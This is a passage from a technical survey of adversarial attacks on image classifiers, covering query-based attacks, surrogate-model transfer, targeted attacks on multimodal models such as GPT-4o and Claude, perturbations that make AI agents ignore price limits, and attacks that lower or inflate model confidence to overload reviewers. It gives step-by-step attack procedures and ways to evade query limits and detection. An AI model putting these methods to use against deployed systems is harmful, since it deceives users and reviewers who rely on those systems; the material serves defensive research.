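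Seeing only the label also greatly increases the number of queries an attacker needs. On ResNet-50, the number needed for misclassification rose from 11 to more than 1,000. The figure of 2.7 million queries for a chosen class comes from early work, and later attacks need far fewer. Even so, HopSkipJump's median distance for a chosen class was 0.091 after 20,000 queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright attribute this partly to the stricter goal and partly to the starting image, from which the search may get stuck far from the best solution.

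Query counts put goals and knowledge on a common scale, which the 2015 grid lacks. An attacker who sees only labels and wants any wrong answer needs a few thousand queries, as does one who sees every probability and wants a particular wrong answer. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different networks, but it suggests that losing the probabilities adds about as many queries as seeking a particular wrong answer.

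### Why a fall in confidence is hard to verify

Confidence reduction is easy for an attacker who sees probabilities, as its place on the scale suggests. In the bagel attack, the researchers could watch the probability of "bagel" fall from 97% to about 0.6%, where "grand piano" overtook it. If any drop counts as success, the attacker can stop at the first query that returns a lower probability.

An attacker who sees only labels cannot observe a drop in the model's confidence. If they move the small classifier's input from (1, 0.5) to (0.87, 0.63), the probability of A falls from 0.72 to 0.61, but the answer is "A" both times. The label changes only if the probability of A falls to one half or lower, and by then the attacker has achieved misclassification, which is a harder goal. Confidence reduction is therefore difficult to confirm on its own, even though it is nominally the easiest goal.

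An attacker who sees only labels can use noise to estimate the model's confidence indirectly. In their label-only attack, Ilyas and colleagues submit 50 copies of an image with slight random noise and use the frequency of the target label as a substitute for its probability. Each gradient estimate needs 50 of these measurements, or 2,500 queries, which explains much of the query count in the table. An attacker who wants to reduce confidence can count how often the noisy copies no longer receive the source label.

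In the small classifier, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each direction changes the label of about 4% of copies of the point (1, 0.5) and about 20% of copies of (0.87, 0.63). A hundred copies of each point are enough to see the difference. Detecting a fall from 0.72 to 0.71 would take about 5,000 copies of each point, because the share of changed labels rises by less than one percentage point.

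This evidence is also ambiguous, because it measures how close the input is to a boundary, not how confident the model is. If the developer multiplied all three scores by 10, every label would stay the same, and so would the 4% and the 20%, but the probability of A would be above 0.99 at both points. The attacker can infer that confidence has probably fallen, but not by how much or to what level. An attacker who needs the probability to be below, say, 0.80 cannot tell from labels alone whether they have succeeded.

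### How much the missing weights matter

Dong and colleagues attacked the same CIFAR-10 models both with access to the weights and with queries alone. They allowed up to 20,000 queries per image and tried to cause misclassification within an L∞ limit of 8/255. The table shows how many images each model still classified correctly. NES is the gradient estimate that Ilyas and colleagues used. NATTACK learns a distribution of perturbations around the image from which a random sample is likely to fool the model.

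| Model | No attack | Repeated gradient steps, with weights | NES, queries only | NATTACK, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| Several diverse networks combined | 94.1% | 12.2% | 12.1% | 2.4% |
| Random noise inside the network | 86.1% | 23.5% | 79.7% | 48.6% |

For the first two models, an attacker who could see the output probabilities and make enough queries did as well as one who had the weights. Testing with NES alone would have made adversarial training look much more effective than it is. The combined networks lost more accuracy to NATTACK than to the gradient attack, so the gradient attack must have missed perturbations that fool them. An attacker with the weights could also have run NATTACK.

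Andriushchenko and colleagues found a larger difference of this kind on an adversarially trained digit classifier. At an L2 limit of 2, PGD with 100 random restarts left 59.8% of images correctly classified, while a single run of the Square Attack left 16.7%. This network's gradients were misleading near the original images, and the Square Attack doesn't use gradients. Its advantage depends on the network, however, and it did far worse than gradient attacks on the face-recognition network with a privacy defence.

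The network with random noise is the exception in the table because its answer to the same image varies from one query to the next, which makes answers harder to compare. In the small classifier, moving from (1, 0.5) to (1, 0.51) raised the probability of B by 0.004. If the model's probabilities varied randomly by 0.01, the attacker could not see that rise in a single comparison. Averaging repeated queries helps, but cutting the random error to a tenth takes 100 times as many queries.

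Brendel and colleagues expected label-only attacks to cope better with randomness than score-based ones. Dong and colleagues' results do not support this for the two label-only attacks they tested, because the noisy network also resisted those. The attack that used the network's weights still reduced its accuracy to 23.5%, so the network is not robust in general. Random noise mainly makes the attacker's measurements less reliable, and many harmful perturbations remain.

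### Query limits and detection

A developer can also restrict queries by limiting their rate or charging for them. Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, according to Chen, Jordan and Wainwright. At that rate, an attack that aims for a chosen class would take under two minutes if the service returned every probability (2,859 queries) and 25 hours if it returned only labels (2.7 million queries). Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2018 that Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At $2.40, an attack on one image would have cost less than a dollar with every probability, about $113 with only the top probability, and about $6,500 with only the label.

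Fees and rate limits therefore deter some attackers much more than others. A limit of 1,000 queries per customer would stop most attempts to force a chosen class on an ImageNet network, but hardly any attempts to cause a misclassification when the attacker can see the full probabilities. Hiding the probabilities makes a limit more effective, but honest customers lose information they may need.

A service may also look for suspicious sequences of queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright note that a system could treat many similar images within a short time as fraud, which would filter out attacks that need very many queries. They tested other defences but not this one. HopSkipJump produces such a sequence, because each round submits at least 100 nearly identical images. The filter could also flag honest customers, such as one who submits successive frames of a video.

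Attackers can respond by spreading their queries over time or over several accounts, or by using fewer of them. *ADBA* (2024) reduces the number of queries in label-only attacks by comparing two directions without precisely locating the boundary in either, which would take several queries per direction. It submits one image in each direction at the same distance from the original, and if only one of them fools the model, that direction is better. Attackers can also start from an image they prepared on a substitute model, as *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) proposes.

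Limiting queries cannot stop an attack that succeeds on its first query. On VGG-16, an older ImageNet network, the Square Attack needed a median of one query at a perturbation limit of 0.05, so its initial pattern of random stripes was enough for at least half of the images it fooled. People can see perturbations of that size. When the limit was 4/255 (about 0.016), which people normally cannot see, the median rose to 115 queries.

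## What can an attacker achieve with a substitute for the model?

An attacker without the target model's weights can train or download a surrogate, which is a model that does a similar job. They then run a gradient attack on the surrogate and submit the altered input to the target. The attack works if the altered input transfers, meaning that it fools the target as well as the surrogate.

The small linear classifier with scores A = 2x, B = 2y and C = −2x shows how this can fail. Suppose the attacker's surrogate has the right formulas for A and C but uses B = 2y + 0.4. If the attacker starts from (1, 0.5) and moves diagonally towards B, the surrogate's output changes after a distance of 0.21. The target still outputs A there, because its boundary is 0.35 from the starting point. Stopping as soon as the surrogate is fooled therefore fails against the target, but continuing to 0.40 in the same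 direction fools both models.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found the same with large image networks. Very small perturbations fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly, so they made the perturbations about ten times as large.

### Why an example made on one model fools another

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that transfer depends only on where the two models' decision boundaries lie relative to the altered input. This is true of the example above, but it doesn't explain why separately trained models end up with similar boundaries. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) confirms that they do, even when the models are of quite different types. It also finds that the examples that transfer between two networks that classify digits span a space of 25 dimensions. The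 more directions such examples span, the more likely two models are to share some of them.

According to *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), attacks transfer better when the gradients of the substitute and the target point in similar directions, and when the target's gradients are large, so that even a poorly aimed perturbation has an effect. The first condition does not seem to be necessary. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of five ImageNet networks were almost at right angles to one another, but when they moved a photograph of an anemone fish along one network's gradient, all five soon misclassified it. These perturbations were probably too large for the gradients at the original image to predict their effect.

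A more basic explanation is that models learn the same fragile patterns from their data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call these patterns "non-robust features". They help predict the right class, but people do not notice them and a small perturbation can reverse them. To test this, the researchers altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network put it in a wrong class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, every label in the new training set looked wrong. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, a new network trained only on this set correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test images, compared with 10% for guessing.

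Some visible features might have leaked into the random version, so the researchers made another in which the true class determined the wrong one. All dogs, for instance, might be labelled as cats. Visible features then pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes. As the explanation predicts, network designs that learned more from this set were also more susceptible to adversarial examples from the network that had produced it. The explanation does not cover every adversarial example, though, because another researcher has constructed some that do not transfer and from which a network cannot learn to classify well.

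*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, so the two are less sharply divided than the word "non-robust" may suggest.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) look for the cause of this vulnerability inside the network. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The features then overlap, so raising one also changes others. An attacker can use these overlaps to push the output towards another class through inputs that seem unrelated to that class.

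Stevinson and colleagues tested this on small networks with an artificial task in which they controlled how often features occurred together. When features occurred independently, each network arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When a strong pattern in the data made every network arrange them in nearly the same way, 98% transferred. In networks with enough dimensions to keep all features apart, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The results show that superposition can cause both vulnerability and transfer, but the researchers do not claim that it is the only cause.

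Their theory also fits the finding in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) that perturbations of an image transferred between classifiers but perturbations of a network's internal values hardly did. If two networks have the same arrangement of features but rotated differently, the same change to the image fools both, while the same change to their internal values affects each network differently.

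These explanations are compatible, and none is generally accepted. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) makes the same point about explanations for why adversarial examples exist in general.

### A surrogate trained on similar data

An attacker at the "training data" level of the 2015 grid can train a surrogate without querying the target. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that between a few percent and almost 100% of adversarial examples transfer from one model to another, depending on the two models and the data.

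Adversarial examples often transfer better between models with similar designs. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between close relatives, such as a smaller and a larger version of the same network. But similarity doesn't reliably help. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, examples from VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than examples from its larger relative ResNet-152 did. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that a shared underlying network mattered more for one attack, and shared pretraining and training data for another. The paper also warns that a low transfer rate may only mean that the surrogate was a poor match. A developer who tests a vulnerable model with one unsuitable surrogate could easily conclude that it is robust.

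How well adversarial examples transfer also depends on the surrogate's robustness. According to *RobustBlack* (2024), examples from ordinary surrogates do not transfer to adversarially trained models. Adversarially trained surrogates produce examples that transfer more broadly. *Defense That Attacks* attributes this to the surrogates' reliance on more meaningful parts of an image. A developer who publishes a robust model therefore gives attackers a better surrogate.

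An attack can work even if the substitute was trained on data from a different subject area, but the results vary widely. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) used four ImageNet networks as substitutes to attack classifiers in other domains, limiting changes to 10 steps on the 256-step brightness scale. The basic version of the attack reduced a bird-species classifier's accuracy to 29%, but a house-number classifier kept an accuracy of 86%, a loss of at most 14 points.

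### A surrogate trained on the target's answers

An attacker with an oracle can use its answers as training labels. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, developed this attack for an attacker who sees only labels and has no large dataset. For handwritten digits, it works as follows:

1. Collect a small set of images, such as ten of each digit.
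2. Ask the target to label every new image in the set.
3. Train the surrogate from scratch on all the labelled images.
4. For each image, use the surrogate's gradient to find the direction in which the probability of the target's label changes most. Move every pixel by 0.1 in that direction and add the result to the set as a new image.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

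The new images are useful because they lie where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so the target's labels for them give a lot of information about the target's boundaries. Surrogates could not learn from images of random noise. The surrogate doesn't have to be very accurate, since it only needs boundaries similar to the target's.

Step 4 doubles the set each time. Starting with n images, ρ rounds require n · 2^ρ queries, so 100 images and six rounds require 6,400. To save queries, the attacker can double the set for only the first σ rounds and then add a random selection of κ images per round, for a total of

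n · 2^σ + κ · (ρ − σ)

With σ = 3 and κ = 400, six rounds take 800 + 1,200 = 2,000 queries. The researchers also reversed the direction of the pixel changes at regular intervals, which made the surrogate agree with the target more often.

The researchers tested the attack on models at three commercial services, MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They uploaded a standard set of handwritten digits to each service, let it train a classifier automatically, and then attacked the classifier without seeing its design or weights. They made the adversarial examples with a single gradient step that changed each pixel by 0.3. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of them when the substitute's first images came from the standard test set. When the researchers drew the first 100 digits themselves on a laptop trackpad, the rate was still 78.72%, although that substitute classified only 67% of ordinary digits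 correctly.

The table shows the results for the other two services. Logistic regression is a linear classifier followed by a softmax, like the small classifier with three scores.

| Queries | Surrogate | Amazon's model misclassified | Google's model misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Neural network | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | Neural network | 95.68% | 91.57% |
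| 2,000 | Logistic regression | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | Neural network | 96.78% | 97.17% |
| 6,400 | Logistic regression | 96.43% | 92.05% |

After 800 of these queries, the attacker could prepare 10,000 adversarial examples without contacting the service again, whereas attacks that only query the target need new queries for each image. The target can also be a decision tree or another model without gradients, because the attacker computes gradients only on the surrogate.

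The success rates need some qualification. Amazon's and Google's models already misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits, and a change of 0.3 to every pixel is large, even if people can still read the digit. Liu and colleagues also object that the attackers chose the training and test data. The attack was less successful on a traffic-sign classifier that the researchers trained locally, which misclassified 64% to 69% of the altered signs.

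Examples transferred more often when the surrogate's design was closer to the target's. Against a local digit classifier, 76% of examples transferred from a surrogate with the same design, 61% to 66% from surrogates with other convolutional designs, and 43% to 54% from surrogates without convolutional layers.

In one experiment, an attack through a surrogate succeeded more often than one using the model's own weights. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist perturbations of up to 0.15, then attacked it with a single gradient step of 0.3. The attack succeeded on 10.12% of examples when they computed the gradient from the classifier's weights and on 38.54% when they computed it from a surrogate. The defence had made the classifier's gradients misleading but left many harmful perturbations that an attacker could find with the surrogate's gradients. An attacker with the weights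 could train a surrogate too. Training against perturbations of 0.3 reduced the surrogate attack's success rate to 1.31%.

### A surrogate trained on twenty images

At the "samples" level of the 2015 grid, the attacker has a collection of the target's inputs and outputs. The attacker in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) has even less. This attacker has at most 20 images from two classes, labels them without the target's help, and never sees an output from the target.

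An ordinary classifier that trains on 20 images memorises them. Li and colleagues instead used an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image and produces a new image from the compressed version. They picked one image of each class as its prototype and trained the network to produce the right prototype for every image, which requires it to learn how the two classes differ. The attacker then alters an image so that the network's output moves away from the prototype of the image's own class and towards the other prototype.

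The next table shows the average accuracy of eight ImageNet classifiers on the altered images, with each pixel changed by at most 0.1. The best auto-encoder produced 20 versions of each output, each with its own pair of prototypes.

| Surrogate | Training images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.29% |
| Auto-encoder that reproduces its input | 20 | 57.78% |
| Auto-encoder with one pair of prototypes | 20 | 33.94% |
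| Auto-encoder with 20 pairs of prototypes | 20 | 31.26% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 36.26% |

The tiny surrogates did slightly better than a network trained on the same 1.2 million images as the targets. The comparison may favour the surrogates, because Li and colleagues describe an extra step that strengthens the attack on the auto-encoders and do not mention it for ResNet-50. They also reduced the accuracy of Clarifai's celebrity recognition from 100% to 15.40%, using only ten face images per surrogate. When they lowered the limit to 0.08, the accuracy was 33.67%.

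According to the 2015 paper, samples would help an attacker only in very large quantities. For misclassification, fewer can be enough. But a limit of 0.1 is more than six times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, and the attacker has to train a new surrogate for each image. Li and colleagues did not try to make the classifier output a chosen class.

### Why a chosen class seldom transfers

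Liu and colleagues measured transfer for both goals on 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all classified correctly. For each photograph, they chose by hand a target class that was far from the true one. They made adversarial examples on one network and tested them on the other four. They then treated each network in turn as the unknown target and attacked the remaining four together, by minimising

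−ln( average of p(t) over the four surrogates )

where p(t) is the probability a surrogate gives to the target class. For misclassification, they used a corresponding formula for the source class.

| Target network | Any wrong class, one surrogate | Any wrong class, four surrogates | Chosen class, one surrogate | Chosen class, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 100% | 1–4% | 38% |
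| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 99% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 98% | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 94% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

The attack reached the chosen class every time on the surrogate, so the low rates are not due to a weak attack. Larger perturbations on a single surrogate did not raise them. The combined attacks on a chosen class also changed the images more, with a root-mean-square change of about 30 brightness steps on average, compared with about 17 for the combined attacks that accepted any wrong class.

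The reason is that an untargeted attack only has to move an image out of the source class's region, whose boundary was in much the same place for all five networks. Beyond that boundary, the networks differ in which wrong class comes next. Liu and colleagues examined a flat slice through the space of images, along one network's gradient and a random direction. Each network assigned between 9 and 21 of the 1,000 classes in that slice, so most target classes did not occur there.

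The small classifier shows the same effect. Suppose a second surrogate has B = 2y − 0.4. An attacker who wants class C can submit (−0.05, 0.2), which this surrogate classifies as C. The target classifies it as B, so the attack causes a misclassification but not the chosen one. To find a point that both this surrogate and the earlier one, with B = 2y + 0.4, classify as C, the attacker has to go further, for example to (−0.05, −0.2), which the target also classifies as C. Different surrogates make different mistakes about the target, so a point that all of them assign to the chosen class depends less on any one mistake.

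Liu and colleagues also submitted their images to Clarifai's general image service, without using it to train a surrogate. For images aimed at a chosen class, Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the real content for 57% of those made with one surrogate and 76% of those made with four. It returned labels close to the chosen class for only 2% and 18%, respectively. Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's, so the researchers had to judge closeness themselves, counting "window" and "wall", for example, as close to "window screen".

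### Targeted transfer in 2025 and 2026

With one surrogate, targeted attacks on ordinary image classifiers are still much harder than untargeted ones. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) compares several targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen class, using the same vision transformer as surrogate. The best reached that class on the surrogate for 85.51% of images, but no attack exceeded 1.41% on any of five other ImageNet networks. The criterion was strict, since the chosen class had to rank first among 1,000. The test protocol in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) also reflects this difference, with 10 gradient steps for an untargeted attack and 300 for a targeted one.

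An attacker can improve targeted transfer by adding content related to the target class to the image. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) defines the chance of targeted transfer as the probability that a classifier drawn from a population of unseen models gives the target class, and offers a proof that such content increases this probability. The proof assumes that an ideal classifier would also favour the target class more as the content is added. With enough of it, however, a person might also start to see the target class.

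The reported rates are much higher against commercial multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Attackers commonly use CLIP, an openly available encoder that converts images and texts into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting description get similar lists. An attacker can alter an image until its list resembles that of a chosen description, and hope that the commercial model interprets images similarly.

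*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that such an attack, with a limit of 16/255, reached its target for 80% of images on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64% on GPT-4 and 54% on GPT-4o. Earlier transfer methods reached 4% to 9% on Claude 3.5. GPT-4 detected 10% of the attacks, and GPT-4o detected 24%. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claims success rates of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

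These figures are hard to compare with each other or with the 1.41% above. A multimodal model answers in free text, so researchers must decide which answers count as a success. For example, "a small dog" may count when the target was "pug". *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which used three CLIP surrogates against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4, measures success partly by how poorly the text fits the image according to CLIP. Any wrong description counts toward success on this measure, so it corresponds to misclassification rather than to a class the attacker chose.

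Using several surrogates still helps. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tests image perturbations that make AI agents ignore price constraints. Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 13% or 16% of cases with one surrogate, 41% with two and 45% with four. The paper describes these figures as rounded and only descriptive. In another test, the attack succeeded in 82% of cases on the reference CLIP encoder, but in only 39% to 52% on three other encoders. Part of its success therefore depends on features specific to CLIP, so using a different encoder gives a developer some protection, but far too little to rely on.

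## When is lowering a model's confidence enough?

Lowering a model's confidence is enough when that confidence determines what happens next. Mohaisen and Chen point to systems that apply a threshold to it. For example, a car might brake only when the probability of "stop" is above a certain level. Below the threshold, a system may do nothing, pass the case to a person, or abstain (give no answer).

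Suppose a marketplace automatically removes a listing if a model's confidence that the goods are counterfeit is at least 90%, and otherwise leaves it online until an employee reviews it. A seller of counterfeits who lowers the confidence from 95% to 85% gains several days of sales, even though the model still classifies the goods as counterfeit.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes a doctor who spends more time on the tumour outlines that a model marks as uncertain. An attacker who raises the uncertainty of every outline wastes the doctor's time, which the paper classes as an attack on availability. Lowering the uncertainty, so that people trust answers they should check, is an attack on integrity.

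### Overloading the reviewers

Suppose a hospital's model classifies 1,000 scans a day and gets 950 right. The hospital accepts any answer with a confidence of at least 0.90, and doctors check the rest. On a normal day, 100 scans fall below 0.90, including 40 of the 50 errors. The doctors have time to check 150 scans, so they correct all 40 errors and 10 remain.

An attacker now alters 300 correctly classified scans so that their confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.85. No label changes, so the model's accuracy is still 95%, but 400 scans a day need checking and the doctors have time for only 150. If they pick those at random, they find on average only 15 of the 40 errors. The hospital could lower the threshold to 0.80, but that would also let through any errors with a confidence between 0.80 and 0.90. If half of the 40 errors are in that range, 30 errors a day get through instead of 10.

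The attacker doesn't need to know the correct diagnoses. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) gives the example of a system that judges whether a patient's data are sufficient for a diagnosis, which someone without medical knowledge can attack by raising the uncertainty for every patient. The hospital wouldn't notice such an attack by tracking accuracy, but could easily notice it from the share of scans below the threshold, which rises from 10% to 40%.

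### Lower confidence and poorer calibration

An attack on confidence may lower the probability of the source class, lower the probability of the top class, or make the model's calibration worse. The first two effects are identical while the label stays the same, because the source class is the top class, but they differ once the label changes. In the panda example, the probability of "panda" fell but the top probability rose, so a system that acts only when the top probability exceeds a threshold would have become more likely to act.

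Calibration is a property of many predictions together. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.80. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Lowering confidence can improve calibration. If a model is always 90% confident but right only 80% of the time, an attacker who lowers its confidence by 10 percentage points on every prediction corrects the calibration. *Calibration Attacks* reports the reverse case, in which raising confidence improved calibration, for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The model was right 93.5% of the time, but its average confidence was only 88.2%. An attack that raised the average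 to 97.4% reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.064 to 0.043.

Confidence can also fall a long way with little effect on calibration if accuracy falls with it. In another of the paper's tests, an attack on two combined networks reduced their average confidence from 92.0% to 63.7%, while the ECE rose only from 0.028 to 0.048. The ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so accuracy must have fallen to between 59% and 69%.

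Some users depend only on how a model's confidence ranks its answers, not on the level of confidence or its calibration. A reviewer who always checks the least certain tenth of all cases needs wrong answers to get lower confidence than right ones. Halving every confidence would ruin the calibration, but this reviewer would still check the same cases.

### Making wrong answers look certain

An attacker may also want to raise confidence. If a bank's model wrongly approves a loan with a confidence of 0.70, an employee may check the decision, but at 0.95 probably nobody will. *Calibration Attacks* also cites user studies in which a few confidently wrong answers were enough to damage people's trust in a model, while unsure but correct answers damaged it less.

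Early attackers manipulated uncertainty estimates to hide misclassifications. Ledda and colleagues describe a defence that ran a network several times with random parts switched off and used the variation in its outputs to detect adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 it caught 96% of them with 1% false alarms. A later attack that also controlled the variation evaded the defence 98% of the time, but needed a notably large perturbation.

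Ledda and colleagues instead reduced uncertainty whether or not the answer was right. They attacked networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the networks' weights and limiting perturbations to between 1/255 and 8/255. Their most effective method pushes the input further into the class that the network already favours. They compared it with an attack that pushes the input towards the most likely wrong class, which raises uncertainty as the input approaches and crosses the decision boundary and lowers it only afterwards. At small limits, making the existing answer look certain was therefore easier than producing a wrong answer that looked certain.

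They also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had never learned. Without an attack, the uncertainty estimates were a good guide to which images to reject. As the perturbation of the unfamiliar images grew, the system began to reject familiar images first.

An attack meant only to cause a wrong label may also make the model's confidence less reliable. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) tested networks that output a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities instead of one set. Attacks designed to change the label also made the networks' uncertainty estimates an unreliable sign of whether an answer was correct.

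### Attacks that leave accuracy unchanged

In 2018, Serban and colleagues wrote that the literature on adversarial examples had not explored confidence reduction. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, then proposed an attack that changes confidence but no labels:

1. Compute the gradient of the confidence in the model's current answer.
2. If the answer is correct, move every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, move every pixel in the direction that raises it.
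3. If the label changes, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If no attempt works, leave the image alone.

They tested it on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. To measure the damage, they let each model answer only the cases it was most confident about, recorded its error rate on those cases, and averaged that rate over every possible share of cases answered. The next table shows this average for two networks. An attacker without access to the target's weights used ten ResNet-50 networks as surrogates and queried the target for labels.

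| Network | Attacker has | Limit per pixel | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | Weights | 0.0005 | 6.9% | 29.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Weights | 0.005 | 6.9% | 55.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Surrogates and labels | 0.005 | 6.9% | 18.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Surrogates and labels | 0.05 | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Weights | 0.005 | 7.0% | 55.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Surrogates and labels | 0.005 | 7.0% | 43.7% |
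| ResNet-50 | Surrogates and labels | 0.05 | 7.0% | 45.7% |

Accuracy over all images stayed at 77.67% for EfficientNet-B0 and 76.01% for ResNet-50. In the second row, the model was wrong on almost all of the 20% of answers it was most confident in. The attack through surrogates did more damage to ResNet-50, probably because the surrogates had the same design.

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain. A version trained on CIFAR-10 answered 77.8% of cases with an error rate of 0.67%. With a limit of 0.005 and access to the weights, the attack raised the error rate to 8.29% at the same coverage.

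The attacker must know which answers are correct to carry out these attacks. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge this weakness and suggest using another accurate model as a guide, or ignoring correctness. For instance, someone who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence in every approval and lower it for every refusal.

An ordinary image file also cannot store changes as small as the smallest limits allow, since 0.0005 is about an eighth of one step on the 256-step brightness scale. The attacker would have to pass unrounded numbers to the model. Even at a limit of 0.005, the average change to EfficientNet-B0's images was only about two thirds of a step when the attacker had the weights, so rounding might remove much of the effect.

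*Calibration Attacks* allowed larger perturbations, up to 0.05, or about 13 steps. The researchers adapted the Square Attack, so the attacker needs only the output probabilities. They kept a change only if it moved the confidence in the intended direction without changing the label, and allowed 1,000 attempts per image. The table shows results for the attack that lowers confidence, tested on 500 images from each collection.

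| Images | Network | Average confidence | ECE | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 91.6% → 46.5% | 0.052 → 0.540 | 43 |
| CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer | 88.2% → 40.4% | 0.064 → 0.572 | 62 |
| German traffic signs | ResNet-50 | 98.0% → 59.1% | 0.019 → 0.396 | 103 |
| German traffic signs | Vision transformer | 92.2% → 49.8% | 0.040 → 0.459 | 88 |

These averages imply a large extra workload for reviewers. With an average confidence of 59.1%, at least 26% of the signs must be below 0.80. Before the attack, when the average was 98.0%, at most 10% of them could have been below 0.80.

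To do the most damage to calibration, an attacker lowers the confidence of right answers and raises that of wrong ones. With accuracy q and K classes, the worst case is a confidence of 1/K for every right answer and 1 for every wrong one, so

largest possible ECE = q × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/K

For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, this limit is 0.991, and the attack reached 0.606.

In four of six tests, a ten-step version of PGD that uses the model's weights lowered confidence less than the query attack did. The strongest gradient steps tend to change the label, so PGD had to weaken or discard them.

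Attacks on confidence also transfer between models. Images altered to lower the vision transformer's confidence reduced ResNet-50's average confidence on CIFAR-100 from 91.6% to 78.0% with the query attack and to 72.9% with PGD.

### Is it cheaper than misclassification?

Galil and El-Yaniv argue that attacks on confidence need smaller perturbations because they don't have to push an input across a decision boundary, but they do not measure the difference. In the small linear classifier, lowering the probability of A to 0.60 took a little over half the distance needed to change the label.

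Whether lowering confidence takes fewer queries than changing the label seems to depend on how far the confidence has to fall. In *Calibration Attacks*, lowering ResNet-50's confidence on CIFAR-100 from about 90% to 80% took a median of 6 queries. The original Square Attack needed a median of 11 to make a ResNet-50 misclassify ImageNet photographs at the same perturbation limit. But pushing confidence on CIFAR-100 as low as possible without changing the label took 43. An attacker with that aim has to discard every change that flips the label, and cannot start with the Square Attack's stripes, which often flip it at once. The comparison is rough because the images and classes differ, but keeping the label evidently takes extra queries.

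Raising confidence takes more queries than lowering it. On the same network, lowering confidence by ten points from 90% took 8.5 queries on average, while trying to raise it by ten points took 36.5 and ended at 99.0%. From 80%, lowering it took 6.5 queries and raising it took 9.8.

The softmax function explains part of this. With two classes, a confidence of p requires their scores to differ by ln(p / (1 − p)). This gap is 1.4 at 80%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. Raising confidence from 90% to 99% therefore changes the gap by 2.4, about three times as much as lowering it from 90% to 80%.

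### Detection and recalibration

Galil and El-Yaniv expected small changes to confidence to be harder to detect than misclassification attacks, and *Calibration Attacks* supports this for several detectors. One detector, which measures how far a network's internal values lie from those of normal images, distinguished attacked images from normal ones with 98.9% accuracy when the attacker used the ordinary Square Attack on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy was 80.5% against the version that lowers confidence, and two other detectors fell to 54.3% and 65.5%. Detection accuracy was much higher on traffic signs when the attacker used PGD, ranging from 86.3% to 93.6%.

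The next table shows how several defences performed on CIFAR-100 against the attack that lowers the model's confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones. All but the last row use ResNet-50. Temperature scaling divides all the model's scores by a constant chosen to improve calibration.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
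| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
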